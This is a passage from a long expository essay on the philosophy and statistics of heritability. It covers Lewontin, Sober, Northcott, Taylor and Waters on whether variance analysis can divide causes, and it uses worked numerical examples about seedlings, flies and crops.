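Lewontin also attacked the belief that removing a source of variation must reduce the total. Jensen had described the environmental variance as the amount that would remain if all genetic differences disappeared. Hogben had already shown Fisher that the remaining variance depends on which genotype or environment one keeps, and the same is true of the seedlings. In the field with 10% of plots watered, water accounts for 75% of the variance. Watering every plot raises the variance from 43.4 to 100, because fertiliser makes a 20 cm difference to watered seedlings, while watering none lowers it to 1. If treating every plot alike simply removed water's 75% share, the variance would be 10.9 in both cases.

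Lewontin thought these problems disappeared if effects were perfectly additive, since the norms of reaction would then be parallel and the mix of genotypes and environments would not matter. He was right about the effects but not about their shares of the variance. In the additive seedling table, fertiliser accounts for 4% of the variance when half the plots are fertilised and half are watered. If the gardener waters 99% of the plots and still fertilises half, fertiliser's share rises to 50%. Heritability therefore depends on the population even without interaction, although additivity does let us apply an estimated effect to a new population.

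### Four reasons for assuming additivity

Since additivity would make the effects transferable, Lewontin asked why people so often assumed it. He found four reasons and rejected them all.

Lewontin called it a prejudice to favor additive models on the grounds that they are the simplest and that main effects usually explain most of what happens. Main effects can be large when a system starts to change and then shrink as it approaches equilibrium, leaving mostly interactions. Natural selection, for example, uses up additive genetic variance. Lewontin admitted that it was unclear how this point applied to genes and environment, so his reply shows only that main effects need not dominate.

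Another defence is that an additive model is a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. This method replaces a complicated curve with a straight line that fits closely near one chosen point. Suppose that $f$ and $w$ are the fractions of the full doses of fertiliser and water that a seedling receives, and that its height in centimetres is

$$h = 10 + 2f + 10w + 18fw$$

This formula reproduces the four heights in the original table. The effect of a full dose of fertiliser is $2 + 18w$, so a gardener who studies nearly dry plots will estimate it at about 2 cm and one who studies well-watered plots at about 20 cm. Each estimate is a good approximation for plots like those the gardener studied. Lewontin answered that defending additivity in this way concedes his point, because the approximation holds only near the population mean.

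People also cite data in which the interaction is small. Lewontin replied that a narrow range of environments can hide an interaction that is large over the whole range. If a gardener waters 99% of the plots and fertilises half, the interaction accounts for 0.8% of the variance, and most field trials would fail to detect it. Fertiliser's effect still falls from 20 cm to 2 cm on any plot the gardener stops watering.

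Finally, Lewontin accused some researchers of assuming near-additivity because it suited their purposes. His example was a graph of hypothetical norms of reaction for IQ in Jensen's 1969 article. The lines never crossed, so the better genotype in one environment was better in all of them. They also spread apart as the environment improved, so enriching everyone's environment would increase the IQ differences between genotypes. Lewontin said there was no evidence for this picture. He was right to ask for some, but Jensen's motives don't affect whether the lines were correct.

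### Flies at three temperatures

Evidence about real norms of reaction was scarce. Lewontin pointed to classic plant experiments, which had found considerable non-additivity, and plotted data that Dobzhansky and Spassky had published in 1944 on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They took fourth chromosomes from a wild population, bred flies with two identical copies of each, and measured how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most did better at some temperatures than others, and many of their lines on the graph crossed.

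If the crossings are real, no order-preserving change of scale can remove them. But Lewontin didn't say how many could be due to sampling error, which can easily reverse the order of two genotypes with similar survival. Three temperatures also give only a rough idea of a curve's shape. Most wild flies carry two different copies of a chromosome, and a normal copy often masks a harmful one, so the inbred flies may have been unusually sensitive to temperature.

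Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta later published a similar experiment on bristle number in strains of the same species. Shen and Feldman report that bristle number depended on temperature and that the effect of temperature differed between strains. These experiments refute the idea that additivity is the natural default, but they can't show how strongly genes and environments interact in human behaviour. Oftedal notes that people often expect more interaction in more complex traits, and she considers both this expectation and Sesardic's opposite view hard to support with data.

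### A population-bound fact can still be causal

Critics of behavioural genetics sometimes go further than Lewontin and say that even a population's variation cannot be divided when causes interact. *Rethinking heritability* (Gamma and Liebrenz, 2019) recounts a good reply from a textbook by the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin and his colleagues. It makes no sense to ask whether length or width contributes more to the area of one rectangle. But in a collection of rectangles that differ a lot in length and little in width, most of the differences in area come from length.

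Suppose a collection of rectangles has lengths of 5 or 15 cm and widths of 9 or 11 cm, with all four combinations equally common. Length accounts for 95% of the variance in area, width for 4% and interaction for 1%. Variance shares can therefore be meaningful even when causes interact. The example does not refute Lewontin, since the shares would reverse in a collection where the widths varied more than the lengths. It is also consistent with his claim that the area of a single rectangle cannot be divided between length and width, because only the variance across the collection has been divided.

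Sesardic mainly replied that a result that holds only for a particular population can still be causal. Oftedal agrees. To show that a genetic difference causes a difference in a trait, one need only show that it does so against some background. She compares this with pressing a key to move a cursor. The key press causes the movement, although it would not if someone had changed the computer's wiring or software. On her account, Sesardic concentrates on the key and Lewontin on the wiring, and each is right for some purposes. A cancer researcher looking for possible causes may reasonably begin with the differences that matter under present conditions. A government planning an education policy intends to change those conditions, so it needs the information that heritability omits.

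Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, defends the causal reading with an example about skin cancer. Of four genotypes, only the fourth raises the risk. Heritability is zero in a population with only the first three genotypes and positive in one with the last three. Both figures are correct, because genetic differences cause differences in risk in the second population and not in the first. Bourrat adds that most causal relationships in biology and the social sciences also depend on background conditions, so anyone who rejects heritability for this reason would have to reject many other causal claims too.

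Bourrat is right that a claim can depend on the population and still be causal. Fertiliser's average effect also varies between fields, from 3.8 cm when the gardener waters 10% of the plots to 18.2 cm at 90%. But the average effect in a field predicts how much its unfertilised plots would gain, on average, if the gardener fertilised them all, which fertiliser's share of the variance does not. Heritability does predict the response to selective breeding, as Lewontin acknowledged, but he considered this academic for humans because human societies change much faster than human genes. His statement that the analysis of variance has "no use at all" is therefore more defensible for social policy than for agriculture or the search for causes of disease. Oftedal suspects that Lewontin would have accepted this restriction.

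Sesardic also argued that heritability should remain similar in populations that do not differ much. This is reasonable if one can tell which differences matter, as the gardener can with water and the seedlings. Oftedal doubts that anyone can for a trait such as IQ, because homes with the same income may differ in ways nobody has measured.

### Taylor's objection to Lewontin's examples

Peter Taylor shares Lewontin's doubts about heritability but thinks Lewontin's illustrations encourage part of the mistake. *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor 2006) examines two examples Lewontin used to show why heritability within groups does not explain differences between them.

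In one of Lewontin's examples, a gardener takes two handfuls of seed from a genetically mixed variety and plants them in two pots of washed sand. Both pots get a nutrient solution, but the solution for the second lacks nitrogen. Conditions within each pot are uniform, so Lewontin said that heritability there is 1, although the difference between the pots is entirely environmental. Taylor replies that heritability within each pot is 0. If the gardener planted a new handful in the same pot, the new plants' heights would not correlate with the old ones, and an analysis of variance would put the differences between seeds in its error term. To get a heritability of 1, the gardener would have to clone each seed and grow the same genotypes again.

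Both figures are defensible because Lewontin and Taylor measure different things. Genetic differences cause all the variation within a pot, but a single planting isn't enough to identify the genotypes responsible or predict the next planting. The disagreement doesn't help Jensen, because on either account the missing nitrogen explains the difference between the pots.

Taylor's other criticism is stronger. In this example, the gardener plants two inbred varieties in soils from several places. Lewontin called the difference between the varieties entirely genetic, because both had grown in the same soils. Taylor reads rough heights from Lewontin's drawing, in arbitrary units:

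| | Soil 1 | Soil 2 | Soil 3 | Soil 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Variety 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The size of the difference between the varieties depends on the soil, so it has both genetic and environmental causes. Lewontin could fairly say that the varieties would not differ in any of these soils if they had the same genes. But by calling the difference "entirely genetic", he assigned a result of interacting causes to one of them, which he had said in his own paper nobody could do.

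Taylor also objects to drawing norms of reaction along a single environmental scale such as temperature. An analysis of variance needs only labelled locations, and it doesn't show what makes one location better than another. Laboratory researchers can control the temperature and plot the result, but behavioural geneticists rarely know which features of a home or school belong on the horizontal axis. The drawings therefore make getting from variance to causes look easier than it is.

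### Interaction in human traits

Whether large interactions occur in human data is an empirical question, which behavioural geneticists took up soon after Lewontin's paper. Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin (1977) treated such interactions as a subject of study in their own right in *Genotype-environment interaction and correlation in the analysis of human behavior*. One way to test for them is to group adopted children by whether their birth parents had much or little education and whether their adoptive parents had much or little education. The averages for the four groups form a table like the one for the seedlings, from which researchers can calculate the interaction.

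Sesardic argued that additivity is common in human behaviour, and cited several authors who had found interactions difficult to detect. Oftedal pointed out that some of them had followed the usual practice of ignoring interactions. A failure to find interactions is better evidence of additivity if the study had enough people and a wide enough range of environments to detect them. Lewontin's position also needs suitable evidence, because data from flies cannot establish a large interaction in IQ.

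*Heritability: Five Battles*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a more recent test, an adoption study by Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2020) in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents on educational attainment were additive. The essay also quotes a blogger's claim that nobody has found important gene–environment interactions in large samples. The essay's author finds this claim reasonable but disclaims expertise. The adoption result is evidence for additivity in this trait, but agencies screen adoptive parents, so such studies include few of the worst homes.

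Other data suggest that the environment changes the influence of genes. Oftedal cites a 2003 study by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer and colleagues, which reported that the heritability of young children's IQ varied with their families' socioeconomic status. This is expected if genes and environment interact, but it does not prove that they do, because heritability can also differ when one group's environments vary more than another's, as it did in the additive seedling table.

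Interactions between genes are a separate matter, and the 2025 essay argues that they are important for personality and mental health but much less so for height. The argument relies on how quickly resemblance declines as relatives become more distant. Fraternal twins share about half of the genetic differences in a population, but only about a quarter of the *pairs* of differences. An effect that requires a particular pair of gene variants will therefore make identical twins alike much more often than fraternal twins.

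Suppose the separate effects of genes account for 10% of a trait's variance, interactions between pairs of genes for 40%, and the shared home for none. The correlation between identical twins is then 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, and between fraternal twins it is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The shortcut of doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of 0.70, although the true value is 0.50 in the broad sense and 0.10 in the narrow sense. The corresponding estimate for the shared home, twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, is −0.20. A share of variance cannot be negative, so a result like this is a sign that the additive model is wrong.

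The essay uses these interactions to explain much of the "missing heritability" of personality, the gap between high estimates from twins and low ones from DNA. Geneticists usually get the DNA estimates by adding up the separate effects of many gene variants, so they miss effects that depend on combinations. For height, blood pressure and probably IQ, the author instead attributes the gap to technical limits such as small samples and rare variants.

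Another possible explanation is that the twin estimates are too high and some of the associations with DNA are not causal. A geneticist's *Book Review* of Turkheimer's *Understanding the Nature–Nurture Debate* describes a 2022 study that attributed about 12% of the variance in educational attainment to common gene variants, but only 4% in comparisons within families, which remove many differences in background. A later study with better methods raised the figures to 14% and 7%. Gene variants can be associated with education without causing it, for example because educated people tend to marry each other or because families with different ancestry live in different conditions.

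Twin studies count some gene–environment interactions as genetic effects, and the reviewer explains that they can also misclassify effects of the home. If a divorce harms one sibling and not the other, the model counts the harm as an effect of the "non-shared" environment, even though both siblings experienced the divorce. A small interaction term, or a model that omits the term, is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small.

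Turkheimer suspects that human behaviour depends on countless small interactions of this kind, each too idiosyncratic to identify, which he calls the "gloomy prospect". His evidence includes a review of 43 studies, which he and Mary Waldron published in 2000. Measured differences in how parents, teachers and friends treated siblings explained less than 5% of the differences in the siblings' outcomes, and almost none in studies that controlled for genes. Yet the environment as a whole can matter considerably. The *Book Review* cites studies in which adopted children had IQs 4.4 points higher on average than siblings who stayed behind. The gloomy prospect is consistent with both findings, but it is hard to test because researchers would find very little even if it were true.

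The dispute in 2025 and 2026 is thus partly about how large the interactions are and partly about what to do while their size is unknown. Shen and Feldman think Lewontin's criticism also applies to *polygenic scores*, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many gene variants. Their reason is that scores from one population often predict less well in another. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, considers these scores more important than heritability because they have practical uses. But he says we know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce a behaviour, whatever its heritability.

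Researchers could answer many of these questions if they had a human norm of reaction. Lewontin thought they could not measure one for a complex trait, because they cannot raise people with the same genotype in many environments. Identical twins who grow up apart provide only two points on the curve.

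## Contribution, difference and contrast, 1988 to 2008

Lewontin supported his claim about single cases with only a few examples. Elliott Sober gave it a fuller argument in 1988, asking why physicists can divide one particle's acceleration between two forces while geneticists refuse to divide one person's height between genes and environment.

### A particle and a person

Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a charged particle at 6 metres per second squared, an electrical force alone would accelerate it at 4 in the same direction, and together they accelerate it at 10. A physicist can calculate the first figure from the masses involved and the second from the charges, then add them. Gravity therefore supplies 60% of the acceleration. This answer is *intrinsic* because it depends only on facts about this case, not on how other particles in the laboratory are accelerating.

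In his other example, Sober asked whether the height of a person called Jane is due more to her genes or to her environment. No law gives the height that Jane's genes would produce by themselves, because she could not have grown without an environment. Geneticists therefore divide the variation in a population instead.

Sober explained the contrast by separating two questions. A cause's *contribution* is how much of the effect it supplied. The *difference* it made is how much the effect would have changed if the cause had been otherwise. His conclusions about the two examples fit into four cells:

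| | The particle | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each cause contribute? | Answerable, intrinsically | Not answerable |
| How much difference did each cause make? | Answerable, intrinsically | Answerable, but not intrinsically |

For the particle, both questions have the same answer. Gravity contributed 6 to its acceleration, and without gravity the acceleration would be 6 lower. This agreement depends on comparing gravity with no gravity. Robert Northcott, later Sober's main critic on this subject, pointed out that one could instead compare the Earth's gravity with the Moon's. The difference is then smaller, although the Earth's gravity contributes as much as before.

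A cause can also contribute to an effect without making any difference to whether it occurs. In another of Sober's examples, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot caused the death, yet Moriarty would have died without it.

### The same Jane in two populations

Sober used a three-by-three table to show why there is no intrinsic answer to how much difference Jane's genes made to her height. The version below has invented heights in centimetres. Jane has genotype 2, grew up in environment 2 and is 170 cm tall.

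| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| Genotype 2 | 150 | **170** | 170 |
| Genotype 3 | 170 | 190 | 190 |

Suppose Jane lives in a population where everyone has genotype 1 or 2 and environment 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. The average height is 160 cm, and Jane is 170 cm tall. An analysis of variance attributes the entire 10 cm difference to her environment, because the two genotypes grow to the same height. Now suppose the same Jane, with the same history, lives among people with genotypes 2 and 3 and environments 2 and 3. The average there is 180 cm, and the analysis attributes her entire 10 cm shortfall to her genes.

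This table has no interaction. Genotype 3 adds 20 cm in every environment, and moving from environment 1 to environment 2 adds 20 cm for every genotype. The answers differ because "if her genes had been otherwise" doesn't specify which other genes she would have had. The first population suggests genotype 1 as the alternative and the second suggests genotype 3.

Jane's genes can be a cause of her height even if they made no difference to it. Sober compared this to Holmes's shot, which caused Moriarty's death even though Watson would have killed him otherwise. Likewise, in the first population, Jane would have grown to the same height with genotype 1.

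The table also assumes that we know how tall Jane would have been with different genes or a different childhood. Sober accepted that if this is unclear, the size of the difference is equally unclear. We cannot raise Jane again to find out, whereas a gardener can plant more seeds of the same variety to see what another treatment would do.

### Height particles and a common currency

The question of how much Jane's genes and her environment each contributed to her height has no answer, and Sober thought this was because of how genes and environments produce height. He imagined a world where each supplied "height particles". In that world, one could count how many of Jane's particles came from each source, much as one could count the bricks laid by each of Lewontin's two bricklayers. Real genes and environments do not contribute in a shared unit like this. Sober conjectured that it makes sense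 to ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes are commensurable in the way they produce their effects. Gravity and electricity meet this condition because both act through forces, which physicists measure in the same unit.

The condition doesn't separate physics from biology. Sober also considered a cannon, whose ball travels a distance that depends on the barrel's angle and the ball's speed as it leaves the barrel. For level ground and no air resistance, the distance is

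$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A ball fired at 100 metres per second and 45 degrees travels about 1,020 metres. Physicists know everything relevant about this process, but they can't say how many of the 1,020 metres came from the angle. The angle and the speed don't each push the ball part of the way.

Sober concluded that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intrinsic answer. It isn't sufficient because in Jane's table the effects of genes and environment add perfectly, yet her height, taken by itself, still can't be divided between them. Likewise, taking logarithms turns the cannon formula into a sum of one term for speed and one for angle, but this doesn't show how many metres either contributed.

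An extension of Lewontin's wall example shows that an effect can be divided between causes even when they don't act additively. Suppose Ann lays 100 bricks a day alone and Bob lays 200. When they work together they compete, so Ann lays 250 and Bob 350, for a total of 600. The interaction is 600 − 100 − 200 + 0 = 300 bricks, half the wall. Anyone who watched them can still divide the wall correctly, because each brick came from one person. Each made a larger difference than the number of bricks they laid, since without Ann the wall would have 400 fewer bricks, and without Bob it would have 500 fewer.

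This corrects the view that interaction alone prevents a division, since some interacting causes have definite contributions. Interaction explains why the differences made by Ann and Bob sum to 900 bricks in a wall of 600, but not why Jane's height has no genetic share. Her height has no such share because no process produces it in separate pieces.

If effects are additive, the gap between a result and a chosen baseline can be divided in only one way, regardless of the order in which the causes are added, but the shares still depend on the baseline. In the additive version of the seedling table, fertiliser accounts for 2 cm of the 12 cm gain, or a sixth. A gardener who already gives nine tenths of the extra water might use that as the baseline, which reduces the gap to 3 cm and raises fertiliser's share to two thirds.

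### Comparing apples with oranges

Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, rejected the demand for a common currency. He thought the important condition was *separability*, which means that at least one cause can produce some of the effect without the other. Gravity and electricity meet this condition, but genes and environment do not, because neither can produce any height alone.

Both conditions give the same result for those examples, so Northcott devised two cases where they differ. In one, two lightning bolts of different sizes strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start a reaction, but together they do. The bolts have a common currency because their energies can be compared in joules, but Northcott saw no reason to give the larger one more credit for a reaction that either happens or doesn't.

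In the other case, Northcott calls his small dog on a windy heath just as a gust blows it towards him. The call works through the dog's brain and the gust pushes its body, so the two causes have no common unit. We can still ask how far the dog would have moved without the call and how far without the gust, and the answers may well differ.

The lightning example is a good objection to the claim that a common currency is sufficient, but Sober conjectured only that it is necessary. The dog example therefore matters more, though it is less decisive. If the call makes the dog walk 5 metres and the gust carries it another 3, each cause has supplied a separate part of the distance, much like Sober's height particles. Sober could reply that the call and the gust do share a currency, in the only sense that matters for dividing the movement between them.

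Northcott also suspected that force is a common currency only because we measure it by a shared effect, such as acceleration. But physicists can calculate the gravitational force on a particle from masses and the electrical force from charges before they observe how it moves. We have no corresponding laws for calculating how many centimetres genes and an environment will each supply.

Even when causes pass the test of separability, part of their joint effect may remain unassigned. The seedling example passes the test, because fertiliser alone adds 2 cm on a bare plot and water alone adds 10 cm. The two treatments can therefore be compared, but 18 of the 30 cm are not assigned to either one.

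### Measuring the difference

Sober had already proposed a way to compare two causes in a single case. In his half of *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, a 1986 symposium with David Papineau, he considered Harry, a smoker with a high-cholesterol diet who has had a heart attack. To find out which factor was probably responsible, Sober compared how much each raised Harry's risk while holding the other fixed. Write $S$ for smoking, $C$ for the diet and $H$ for a heart attack. Smoking is the more powerful factor if

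$$P(H \mid S, C) - P(H \mid \text{not-}S, C) > P(H \mid S, C) - P(H \mid S, \text{not-}C)$$

The first term is the same on both sides, so the test reduces to whether smoking without the diet is riskier than the diet without smoking.

With two causes, each either present or absent, the ranking is the same whether one adds each cause alone or removes each from the pair. Water's effect exceeds fertiliser's by 8 cm both when they are added (10 − 2) and when they are removed (28 − 20). In the lung cancer data, smoking's effect exceeds that of asbestos by 28 cases per 10,000 either way. Interaction therefore leaves the ranking intact even though it makes the shares indeterminate. With a third cause, the two rankings can differ, because adding each cause alone compares single causes, while removing each one compares the pairs that remain.

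Sober warned that Harry's question might not be well formed. If smoking and cholesterol cause heart attacks in different ways, it may make sense to ask which of them was responsible. If they work in basically the same way, the question may resemble asking whether a person's height is due to genes or environment. Finding out which of two alternative causes produced the heart attack therefore requires two distinguishable routes. This is consistent with his later demand that causes be commensurable, because that demand applies when we ask how much each of two joint causes supplied, and answering that requires a shared unit.

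Harry's risk also depends on other facts about him, such as how much he exercises. Sober would hold fixed everything known about Harry and average over the rest, weighting each possibility by its probability. If a gardener knows only that a seedling comes from a field where half the plots got extra water, the expected effect of fertiliser is 11 cm. Once the gardener learns that this seedling got extra water, the expected effect becomes 20 cm.

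Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gave a general definition of a cause's strength:

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

Here $E$ is the size of the effect, $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is the alternative level, and $W$ is the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. The definition follows the logic of a controlled experiment. For the 40 cm seedling, with the other treatment held in place, fertiliser has a strength of 40 − 20 = 20 cm and water has 40 − 12 = 28 cm.

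A cause has no single strength on this definition, because the result depends on both the background and the alternative. Northcott thought this was right. Jane's genes made no difference to her height compared with genotype 1, but made her 20 cm shorter compared with genotype 3. Both statements are about Jane and remain true whichever population she belongs to. The population mattered only because it supplied an unstated alternative.

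Sober had concluded that the magnitude of a cause need not be "local" even if causation is. Northcott replied that other plants only provide evidence of how this plant would have grown under another treatment. He was right that the difference a treatment makes is a fact about the single case once someone specifies the alternative, but as Sober saw, the single case doesn't determine which alternative to use.

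An alternative can also be an average over several levels. In one of Northcott's examples, a corn plant of the most expensive strain reaches 145 cm with the best fertiliser. With the two other fertilisers it would have reached 115 and 85 cm, an average of 100 cm, so the best fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm. The two other strains would have reached 140 and 135 cm with the best fertiliser, an average of 137.5 cm, so the expensive strain made a difference of 7.5 cm. Northcott required a suitable weight for each alternative, and feature attribution does much the same when it compares an input with a background distribution.

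### The farmer's choice

Northcott's main target was the use of ANOVA to rank causes. He invented a population of plants in which all nine combinations of breed and fertiliser are equally common:

| | Genetically modified (GM) breed | Normal breed | Old breed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fertiliser | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Average fertiliser | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Cheap fertiliser | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
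| Mean | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

ANOVA can compare the factors by their *sums of squares*, which add up the squared deviations from the overall mean instead of averaging them. Each level's mean counts three times because it comes from three plants:

$$\text{Breed: } 3(5^2 + 0^2 + 5^2) = 150 \qquad \text{Fertiliser: } 3(30^2 + 0^2 + 30^2) = 5400$$

Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variation. A farmer who wants taller plants might conclude that better fertiliser is the best investment, but this depends on which changes are available. Write F1 and B1 for the present mixtures, in which a third of the plants get each fertiliser and a third belong to each breed. Northcott considered two alternatives to each:

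| Change | What the farmer does | Gain in average height |
|---|---|---|
| F1 to F2 | Gives expensive fertiliser to 40% of plants and each of the others to 30% | 3 |
| F1 to F3 | Gives expensive fertiliser to half the plants and each of the others to a quarter | 7.5 |
| B1 to B2 | Makes two thirds of the plants GM and a sixth each of the other breeds | 2.5 |
| B1 to B3 | Makes all the plants GM | 5 |

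If the farmer can afford either F3 or B2, fertiliser is the better purchase. If the choice is between F2 and B3, changing the breed is better, because it gains 5 units instead of 3. The sums of squares are 5400 and 150 in both situations.

The second choice compares unequal changes, and a defender of ANOVA could object to that. Moving to F2 gives expensive fertiliser to only one plant in fifteen that didn't have it before, whereas B3 replaces two thirds of the breeds, so fertiliser has a far larger effect per plant changed. But farmers choose between the options they can buy, and those rarely involve equal changes. The example is a strong argument against reading ANOVA's ranking as advice, though it doesn't show that the ranking describes the variation in the field wrongly.

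The table has no interaction, so this failure has a different source from the ones Lewontin emphasised. ANOVA measures how much the plants' heights vary across the existing levels of a factor, but the farmer wants to know how much a new mixture would raise them.

The same ranking is a good guide for a different goal. Northcott imagined a buyer who wants plants of equal height. The variance in height across all nine plants is about 617. Planting only the GM breed lowers it to 600, while using only one fertiliser lowers it to about 17. Northcott could handle this goal too, by letting $E$ stand for the variance of height instead of height.

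Northcott also gave an example with interaction. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one of them:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain would raise the yield by 4 and the new greenhouse by 2, so the farmer should buy the strain. ANOVA ranks the greenhouse higher. Both strains average 5, so strain has a sum of squares of zero, while the greenhouses average 6 and 4, which gives a sum of squares of 4. This ranking is wrong for the farmer because the averages include the yield of 2 from buying both, which the farmer can't afford.

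Northcott took this to mean that ANOVA would support choosing the new greenhouse. That goes too far, because a sum of squares has no sign, and the new greenhouse has the lower average. The interaction accounts for 16 of the total sum of squares of 20, so any competent analyst should know not to rely on the averages. The example does show that main effects can mislead someone making a single decision, even with perfect data.

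In *Pearson's Wrong Turning*, Northcott (2005) traces the problem to Karl Pearson, who deliberately designed his measures of association not to measure causation. Researchers later used such measures to draw the causal conclusions he had avoided. Northcott agreed with Lewontin that norms of reaction are a better guide to interventions, but each curve still assumes a fixed background, so a curve for fertiliser on dry plots will mislead a gardener who starts watering.

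### Why strengths are not shares

Northcott called the single-case claim about genes and environment a truism but denied that it was true. He thought it seemed right only because people implicitly compare each cause with its complete absence. A plant with no genes or no environment would have no height. By that comparison, each cause in the corn example has a strength of 145 cm out of 145 cm, so neither is stronger.

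The strength of each cause depends on the alternative it is compared with. The expensive fertiliser accounts for 30 of the GM plant's 85 units when compared with average fertiliser, and the GM breed accounts for 5 when compared with the normal breed. Northcott thought that suitable alternatives could even make the breed more responsible than the fertiliser. No alternatives in his table would do this, because switching to the worst breed lowers the plant's total by only 10 units, while switching to even the second-best fertiliser lowers it by 30. The comparison would need a breed worse than any in the table, or a fertiliser almost as good as the expensive one.

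These comparisons make sense, and they refute anyone who thinks nothing quantitative can be said about the causes of a single result. But dividing responsibility also requires parts that add up to a whole, which Northcott's strengths often don't:

| Result | Alternative | Strengths | Their sum | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM plant, 85 units | Normal breed, average fertiliser | 5 and 30 | 35 | 35 |
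| Corn plant, 145 cm | No genes, no environment | 145 and 145 | 290 | 145 |
| Seedling, 40 cm | No fertiliser, no extra water | 20 and 28 | 48 | 30 |

The strengths are shares only in the first row, where the effects are additive. Northcott noticed the problem with the corn plant and asked whether each cause should get half the credit. He answered that there was no paradox, because the strength of genes and environment *together* is also 145 cm, so no strength exceeds the total effect. His answer shows that the measure is consistent, but it also implies that one can't add the strengths of separate causes, as dividing the effect into shares would require.

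The corn plant is an extreme case of interaction. Genes alone produce 0 cm of height, an environment alone produces 0 cm, and the two together produce 145 cm, so the interaction is 145 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 145 cm, the plant's whole height. The effects of strain and fertiliser are additive only at levels that let the plant grow.

The lightning bolts have the same structure. Northcott remarked that all the strengths in the example must be zero or maximal. His definition gives each bolt full strength if the background $W$ includes the other bolt, and zero strength if it does not. For the seedling, the same choice of background determines whether fertiliser has a strength of 2 or 20 cm.

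Turning the strengths into percentages doesn't help. Northcott offered a relative version of his measure, which divides the strength by the actual level of the effect:

$$\frac{E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)}{E(C_1 \,\&\, W)}$$

For the seedling, this gives 20/40 = 50% for fertiliser and 28/40 = 70% for water. Each percentage is the proportion of its height that the seedling would lose without that treatment. The two can't be proportions of responsibility, because they sum to 120% even without counting seed, soil or light.

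Northcott wanted one account of causal strength for every science, whereas Sober had concluded that different sciences understand the problem differently. Northcott analysed Holmes's shot by changing the alternative it was compared with. The shot made all the difference to Moriarty's death compared with nobody shooting (1 − 0 = 1), but none compared with Watson shooting (1 − 1 = 0). The choice of alternative explains why both answers seem right.

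Ann and Bob's wall is harder for a unified account to handle. Ann laid 250 bricks, but without her the wall would have had 400 fewer bricks if Bob were there and 100 fewer if he weren't. Neither difference equals her contribution, and the only way to find that is to count the bricks she laid. Northcott's formula is a good general measure of difference, but contribution, where it exists, is a separate quantity.

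Philosophers still disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it can, while others consider degrees of causation an illusion. Even if Demirtas is right, degrees of causation need not be shares of an effect, just as one room can be warmer than another without their temperatures being parts of a total.

### Causes that actually vary

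Another response was to ask which causes actually varied, instead of measuring their strength. Mill had wondered what, apart from our interests, could justify calling one condition "the cause" of an event and the others background. In biology, the question is why geneticists single out genes when a trait depends just as much on the rest of the cell. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argued that the distinction between cause and background can be a matter of fact.

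Waters distinguished *potential* difference makers, which would change the effect if they changed, from *actual* difference makers, which do vary in a given population and account for at least part of the variation in the effect. His example was the classical experiments on eye colour in fruit flies. Many things in a fly's cells could alter its eye colour, but in some experimental populations only one of the genes that affect eye colour varied. That gene was the actual difference maker, regardless of what the experimenters were interested in.

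In a field of seedlings where every plot gets fertiliser and only water varies, water is the actual difference maker and fertiliser only a potential one. The roles are reversed if every plot gets water and only fertiliser varies.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepted that the facts determine the actual difference makers once someone has chosen a population. He objected that Waters had treated this choice as merely specifying the effect to explain, when it also limits which levels of each cause count. A fly's eye colour depends both on having one version of the gene rather than another and on having a certain protein rather than lacking it. Only the gene is an actual difference maker, because every fly in the chosen population has the protein. Interests therefore affect which causes are actual difference makers through the choice of population, and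 Northcott concluded that Waters had not shown genes to be causally special.

Northcott's objection succeeds against the claim that genes are privileged regardless of our interests. It hardly weakens the distinction as a research tool, because someone who wants to know why these flies differ has already chosen the population. But the distinction can't divide a result between its causes. If half the plots get water and half, chosen independently, get fertiliser, both are actual difference makers, and there is still no unique way to divide the 40 cm seedling's height between them.

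Waters also compared causes by what *Causal selection in context* (2025) calls fine-grained causal specificity. A cause is specific in this sense to the extent that its different values lead to different values of the effect, like a dial rather than a switch. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* explains how this applies to the sequence of a protein. Enzymes that splice genetic messages may, like DNA, be actual difference makers, but Waters considered DNA more specific. Transfer RNA, which helps assemble proteins, usually doesn't vary between cells or individuals, so in many populations it makes no actual difference, even if altering it could change the protein just as precisely.

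## Averaging over orders in game theory, epidemiology, regression and law, 1953 to 2017

Clara and David are consultants thinking of forming a partnership. Clara would earn £2,000 a month alone and David £10,000, but together they would earn £30,000. If each takes only what they could earn alone, £18,000 is left over. If each demands what the firm would lose if they left, Clara asks for £20,000 and David for £28,000, which is £18,000 more than the firm earns. The seedling table raised the same problem, but the partners have to settle on an answer because all the money has to go to someone.

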